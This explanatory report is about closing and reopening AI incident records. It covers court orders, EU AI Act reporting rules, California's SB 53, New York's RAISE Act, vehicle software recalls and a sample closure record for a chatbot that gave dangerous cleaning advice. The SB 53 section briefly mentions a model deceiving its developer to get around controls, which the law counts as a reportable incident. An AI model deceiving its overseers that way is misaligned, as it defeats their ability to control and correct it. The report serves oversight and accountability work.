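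The parties can avoid much of this by writing the order around a result. Anthropic's order comes close, since it lets the company change the guardrails as long as the new ones work as well. Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also allows a federal judge to release a party from a final order when continuing to apply it would be unfair. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a Boston sheriff had agreed to house prisoners one to a cell and later had too many prisoners to do so. The Supreme Court held that a party who wants to change such an order must show a significant change in the facts or the law and propose a revision suited to that change. A much better safety method could plausibly count as a significant change if the company had evidence that it worked.

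The drawback of this reply is that a result is harder to check than a filter. Anyone with access can confirm that a filter is switched on, but to confirm that dangerous answers are rare, someone has to write questions, grade the answers and agree with the company about what counts as dangerous. Where the parties distrust each other, it may be better to use a rigid term for a short period and replace it with a looser one once they have agreed on a test.

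The objection is stronger against statutes. Minnesota's legislature can't revise its definition every time xAI improves its filters, and a company facing $500,000 per violation has good reason to block some harmless pictures. xAI also complains that the law can punish a company that has safeguards and enforces them. A legislature could address both problems by reducing the penalty for companies that pass an independent test, but it would have to decide who runs the test.

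A second objection is that binding terms discourage quick fixes. A company may hesitate to install a good guardrail if it expects someone to ask a court to make it permanent. It may also worry that the guardrail will be used as evidence against it. In October 2025 Judge Lee considered whether the publishers could sue Anthropic for contributing to infringement by Claude's users. They had to allege plausibly that Anthropic knew of specific infringements. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how they relied on the guardrails, alleging that Anthropic had added some before the suit because it had caught Claude reproducing lyrics, and that it learned of another request each time a guardrail was triggered. Anthropic said this was untrue, but the judge had to accept the allegations at that stage, and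 she let the claim proceed.

In their 2026 motion, the publishers also say that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors. A cautious lawyer might conclude that plaintiffs will use a guardrail against the developer whether it comes early, as proof of knowledge, or late, as proof of indifference. Rule 407 would not have helped in October 2025, because it limits what a jury may hear, not what a complaint may allege.

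Doing nothing would still have been riskier. Under the test Judge Lee applied, the operator of a computer system can be liable if it knows of specific infringing material and could "take simple measures" to prevent further damage, but continues to provide access. A guardrail is evidence that the company took such measures. The binding order also did not hurt Anthropic in that ruling. The judge relied on the publishers' allegations about guardrails and monitoring that predated the order and were separate from it, and the order provides that nothing in it is an admission.

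The worry about monitoring is harder to answer, because a company has to record failures to find out whether its fix works, and those records may later help someone sue it. Courts could reduce the problem by setting lower penalties for companies that act on the failures they find. Until courts do so reliably, a reviewer should expect some companies to keep poorer records than they could, and should ask for the monitoring data before accepting that a guardrail has had no failures.

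### Terms that would fit Dana's case

Dana could settle her request for an injunction without giving up her claim for hospital bills, just as the publishers settled one request and kept the rest. A stipulated order in her case might contain these terms:

- **Result.** The company will not offer any version of the chatbot to workplaces unless an independent chemist has tested it on 3,000 new questions about cleaning products and found no dangerous answers. By the 3/n rule, such a test would limit the likely failure rate to about 0.1 per cent.
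- **Later models.** The duty applies to every model and product that can answer such questions, including voice products, and the test is repeated after any update that could affect the answers.
- **Changes.** The company may replace the filter or retrain the model whenever it likes, if the new version passes.
- **Complaints.** Any workplace customer or cleaner may report a dangerous answer, and the company must reply in writing within 14 days.
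- **End date.** The order lasts five years, and either side may ask the judge to shorten or extend it.

The company would probably resist the second term most, because it may update the chatbot every week and can't hire a chemist each time. Dana could accept a smaller test for minor updates, perhaps 300 questions, though passing it would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 per cent. She might also give up the end date in exchange for a right to see the results. Without them, she couldn't tell that the company had broken the order until another cleaner was hurt.

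## Recording an incident as resolved and reopening it

Most AI incidents never reach a judge, so the developer usually decides when to stop work on them. Laws in Europe and the United States now require some developers to report serious incidents to a government body. These laws set tight deadlines for the first report but very few conditions for closing the incident.

### What "resolved" means in the EU's Code of Practice

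The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they will comply. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code applies to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes any model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would bind only about 5 to 15 companies.

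The deadline for the first report depends on the harm, and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

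If Dana had worked in Dublin and her company had signed the Code for a large enough model, the company would probably have had fifteen days to report her poisoning. The Commission's draft guidance on a related part of the Act counts a condition that puts someone in hospital as serious harm to health.

While an incident is "unresolved", the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident "has been resolved". The Code's glossary defines an incident as resolved once the company has "adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible", and to assess and reduce any related systemic risk.

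That definition depends on what the company has done and doesn't mention evidence that those steps worked. Read literally, it would let Dana's company add a filter, offer to pay her hospital bills and call the incident resolved the same day. The final report has to contain more, including an analysis of the root cause, the inputs and outputs involved, any safeguards that failed, and related near misses. But the AI Office may not receive all of this until two months after the company declares the incident resolved.

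The AI Office could insist on a stricter reading, under which a measure counts as mitigation only if it reduces risk. The Code calls for signatories to interpret its terms in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Signatories also promise to keep assessing their models after release and to take serious incidents into account. But the company makes the first decision, and the Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve it.

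The reporting schedule may also influence whether a company declares an incident resolved. The company can end its monthly updates by declaring the incident resolved, or delay the final report and its root-cause analysis by leaving the incident open. A reviewer who sees "resolved" in a report should ask for the date of that decision and the test results the company had on that date.

### Article 73 and the risk of patching away the evidence

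Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. An app that writes cleaning instructions would probably not be covered. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone died. The limit is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries.

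After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The national authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. Article 73 doesn't define "resolved" or require the provider to prove that its correction worked.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists changes that could count, including updating the software of the parts involved, overwriting training data and modifying log files. An ordinary patch could therefore break the rule if the provider installs it before informing them.

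The provider has to notify the authority but doesn't have to wait for permission, so it can patch a dangerous product within the same hour. It should also save the old weights, system prompt and logs. Dana's company would be wise to do this even where no law requires it, because without the old version nobody can check later whether the company found the right cause.

The European Commission's draft *Reporting Template* (2025), which accompanies the guidance, has the company report whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate. This is close to a standard for closure, but the company assesses itself and answers by ticking a box. The template also states that submitting it does not amount to a conclusion that its contents are complete or accurate.

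Published sources disagree about when Article 73 takes effect. An online edition of the law, EU AI Act's *Article 73*, gives 2 August 2026. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for most listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later dates seem right in practice. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that EU lawmakers left the date of Article 73 unchanged but postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, the law classes no provider's system as high-risk.

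### Commitments that the AI Office can reopen

The same amendments created the clearest rule for reopening a closed case. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. ChatGPT would normally fall in the first group and Grok's feature on X in both.

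If the AI Office investigates such a system, the company can offer commitments to comply with the Act. Under Article 75b, the AI Office may make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". It must reject them if it thinks they can't ensure effective compliance. Once it has accepted them, it may reopen the case if:

- a fact on which it based the decision has materially changed;
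- the company breaks its commitments;
- the company gave it incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

A company that breaks a binding commitment risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can add penalties for each day the breach continues, and it must publish its decisions.

The first ground suits AI products particularly well, because a new model or system prompt could be a material change even if the company has kept every promise. The AI Office can reopen the old case, whereas a plaintiff whose claim a US court dismissed as moot usually has to file a new suit when the conduct returns.

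However, Article 75b concerns compliance with the AI Act, and a company can comply while its product still harms people in ways the Act doesn't cover. The AI Office may reopen a case but doesn't have to. A separate article covers the most advanced models themselves, rather than products built on them. It lets the Commission accept binding commitments but lists no grounds for reopening.

### California and New York

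Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required developers of advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights. They also include cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

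An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. A single cleaner's poisoning would not qualify, nor would most of the incidents that have led to lawsuits over chatbots.

SB 53 requires the developer to say when the incident happened, why it qualifies and what occurred. It doesn't require the developer to show that it has fixed anything, and it sets no test for closing an incident. Outsiders can't easily check whether a problem has been fixed, because the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025). Officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor and other agencies. From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must also send the legislature a yearly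 report on the incidents it has reviewed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, but the final version dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

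The amendments bring New York's law closer to California's and give New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might be able to use that power to ask developers for proof that a fix worked.

| Rules | What the developer must report | First report | What it must show before closure |
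|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days | That it adopted corrective measures; a root-cause analysis follows within 60 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | No test for closure, but it must investigate and take corrective action |
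| California's SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | Apparently nothing, unless the regulator adds a rule |

A developer can satisfy all four of these rules without showing that the behaviour is unlikely to return, whereas a US court places a similar burden on a defendant who stops the challenged conduct after being sued.

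### How vehicle regulators check a software fix

Car regulators have more experience of this problem. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must recall the vehicles, even if it can repair them with an over-the-air software update. It must describe the defect and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), then report how many vehicles it has repaired. NHTSA can later open an investigation, called a recall query, into whether the remedy was adequate.

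In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because of Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed but needs the driver to keep watching the road. NHTSA had been investigating crashes since 2021 and concluded that Autopilot's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed but sent out an update with more prominent warnings, further checks on drivers' attention, and suspensions for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

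NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse had apparently played a part. At the same time, it opened a recall query into the update, because updated cars were still crashing and its own first tests of them had raised concerns. The agency soon counted 20 crashes of updated cars in which it believed Autopilot was in use. Tesla had also told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. The query was still open a year later.

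A chatbot company can create the same weakness by offering its fix as a setting. Suppose Dana's company adds a "safe cleaning advice" mode, and half of the employers turn it off because it makes the instruction sheets longer. The company could still truthfully say that every employer has the fix. For any fix that users control, the reviewer should ask how many have it switched on.

A software fix can reach every vehicle in a fleet and still fail, as happened with Waymo's driverless taxis. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed one of them driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In November the school district in Austin, Texas, said Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those violations came after Waymo said it had updated the software to solve the problem.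 The district asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day, and Waymo declined.

Waymo filed a recall in December covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the updated software. The district then reported more violations, bringing its total to more than 20 by January 2026. That month the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

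Waymo replied that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and nobody had been hurt in the Austin cases. Both points matter to the overall safety of Waymo's cars, but they don't show that the company had fixed its software to stop for school buses.

The district could contradict Waymo because cameras on its buses record passing traffic. Few people harmed by a chatbot have similar evidence. Dana's employer could collect evidence nearly as good by saving every instruction sheet the chatbot produces and having someone check a few each week.

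### What companies are reported to do after an incident

No agency opens recall queries for chatbots, so the broadest picture of how companies respond comes from the news reports that Popchanovska and colleagues took from three incident repositories. The researchers added four categories to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk: corrective and restrictive actions, legal enforcement, financial measures, and avoidance and denial.

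The classified entries carry about 24,000 labels, roughly three and a half each. The four new categories account for 37 per cent of the labels in two of the repositories and 42 per cent in the third. Between 77 and 81 per cent of the classified entries have at least one label from these categories. The new categories also include lawsuits, payments and denials, so restrictions and rollbacks must make up less than about two fifths of reported responses. Some technical fixes may fall under the older categories instead.

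Popchanovska and colleagues treat denial as a response that can prolong harm. They draw on safety researcher Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents, in which each level of an organisation needs accurate feedback from the level below to keep a system safe. A company that denies an incident blocks or delays the feedback that regulators and courts need to act. It may also close its own record early because it has decided there was nothing to fix.

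Public databases don't necessarily correct this. The OECD's *Dutch Court Bans Grok AI's Nude Image Generation After Harmful Outputs*, an entry in one of the three repositories, lists the industry, the people affected and the types of harm. An AI-generated explanation describes the harm as "direct and ongoing". The entry has no field for whether the incident has been resolved, so a reader in December 2026 can't tell from it whether the harm is still ongoing.

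### Tracking a type of harm by its rate

A company may fix one incident while others like it keep happening. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking types of harm the way health agencies track diseases. It warns that reports can rise because the product has become more dangerous, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention.

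Dividing the number of incidents by some measure of use fixes the second problem. Suppose Dana's company confirms six dangerous answers in January, when users ask 100,000 questions about cleaning, and six more in June, when they ask 600,000. The count hasn't changed, but the rate has fallen from six to one per 100,000 questions. Similarly, the 20 crashes of updated Teslas don't by themselves show whether the update helped. To judge that, NHTSA would need to know how far drivers had travelled with Autopilot on and how often they had crashed before the update.

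Abraham and colleagues sort types of harm into six phases:

| Phase | What is happening |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has observed an incident, though some may have gone unnoticed |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the system |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
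| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, though the risk remains |

A harm can also return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working. None of the phases is called "resolved", and even in the best long-term outcome, someone continues to count incidents.

The idea was tested on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and has records of the miles they drive. News coverage was much patchier. The AI Incident Database, which relies on such coverage, recorded 75 incidents involving these cars between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57 per cent of months. On average, an incident was reported after 170 days.

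That delay weakens a common argument for closing an incident, which is that no new cases have appeared. If Dana's company points out that the database shows no new poisoning for six months, the reports may not have arrived yet. The company's own complaints line should receive reports sooner, provided injured people know about it.

For most AI products, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven. In a second case study, on deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked popular deepfake software on GitHub. They concluded that statistics alone could not place a harm in the right phase, even for cars. They want panels of experts to decide, using the statistics as one source of evidence. Panel members could disagree or be wrong, but the panel would have to publish a judgment that others could challenge.

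Rates are less useful for deciding whether a single incident is resolved. If dangerous cleaning advice becomes ten times rarer across the industry, one company's chatbot may still have the fault that injured Dana. A reviewer can close the record of her incident once its cause is fixed, and a public body can keep tracking chemical injuries linked to chatbots.

### Why records need to close

No test can prove that a chatbot will never repeat a dangerous answer, but keeping every incident open for that reason can delay work on new ones, because the same people review them all. Suppose a safety team can examine ten records a week and has 200 open, 180 of which concern faults that nobody has seen for a year. Examining them all would take 20 weeks, and a new report about a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm himself may wait behind dozens of old ones.

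The European Commission's draft guidance limits the reporting duty to serious incidents, partly because authorities could otherwise receive too many reports that need no action. A record left open after the work is finished adds to the same problem.

Being able to close an incident also gives a company a reason to finish the work. If an incident stays open no matter how much the company spends on testing, managers may prefer to spend the money elsewhere. An engineer is more likely to finish the last item on a list when doing so will close the record.

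People may stop looking for problems once a record is closed. The reviewer can reduce this risk by writing down, before closing the record, which events will reopen it and who will watch for them. A company that refuses to name any such event is asking the reviewer to trust that nothing will change.

### A closure record for Dana's incident

If a reviewer examines the incident on 30 September, six months after the patch, and the judge has signed the stipulated order between Dana and the company, the record might look like this:

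| Question | What the reviewer found | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Has the harm stopped? | The company knows of no dangerous answer in any product since 23 March. It asked 412 employers to destroy their printed sheets, and 371 have confirmed that they did. | Open: 41 employers have not replied |
| Does the company know the cause? | A line in the system prompt told the chatbot never to refuse a cleaning question. On a saved copy of the old version, 38 of 1,000 answers were dangerous with the line and 2 without it. No release test had covered mixing products. | Closed: the company deleted the line, added a filter and wrote new release tests |
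| What do the tests show? | An independent chemist found no dangerous answers to 3,000 new questions, so the failure rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. The chemist also found none among 6,000 answers to real users in August, which puts the rate for those users below about 0.05 per cent. | Closed for the current version |
| How could the fix come undone? | Any two engineers together can edit the prompt or switch off the filter. A new model, language or voice product might bypass the filter. | Watched: the safety manager gets an alert when either changes |
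| What binds the company? | The stipulated order requires a new test for every later model and lasts five years. | In force |
| Which claims remain? | Dana's claim for her hospital bills and lost wages is going to trial. | Open: with the lawyers |

The reviewer should not close this record yet, because a cleaner could still follow one of the old sheets. The company should give a named employee two weeks to call the 41 employers. Once every employer has destroyed its sheets or confirmed that it never printed any, the reviewer can close the record, even though Dana's claim for money continues. Her trial needs lawyers and witnesses, so keeping engineers on the incident would not help her.

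The experiment with the old prompt also shows how much depends on the filter. Even without the bad line, the chatbot gave 2 dangerous answers in 1,000, which would be about 12 a month at 6,000 questions a month if somebody switched the filter off. The reviewer should therefore treat a filter outage as a reason to reopen the record, without waiting for an injury.

Any of these events would reopen it:

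- Someone confirms a new dangerous answer, or another injury from following the chatbot's advice.
- The filter is off for more than a day, or the deleted line returns to the prompt.
- The company releases a model, language or product that can answer cleaning questions without repeating the chemist's test.
- The company breaks the stipulated order, or a court ends or weakens it.
- The reviewer learns that some of the evidence was wrong, for example because engineers saw the chemist's questions before they finished the patch.

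The last of these resembles the AI Office's power to reopen a case that rested on misleading information. It also gives the company a reason to be accurate from the start, since a mistake it admits in September does it less harm than one a journalist finds in December.

A reviewer can reopen only part of the record. If the company launches a new model in November and skips the test, the reviewer reopens the question about tests and leaves the finding about the old prompt in place. If the new model then gives a dangerous answer even though the bad line is gone and the filter is working, the reviewer has to reopen the question about the cause as well, because the company's explanation no longer accounts for what happened.
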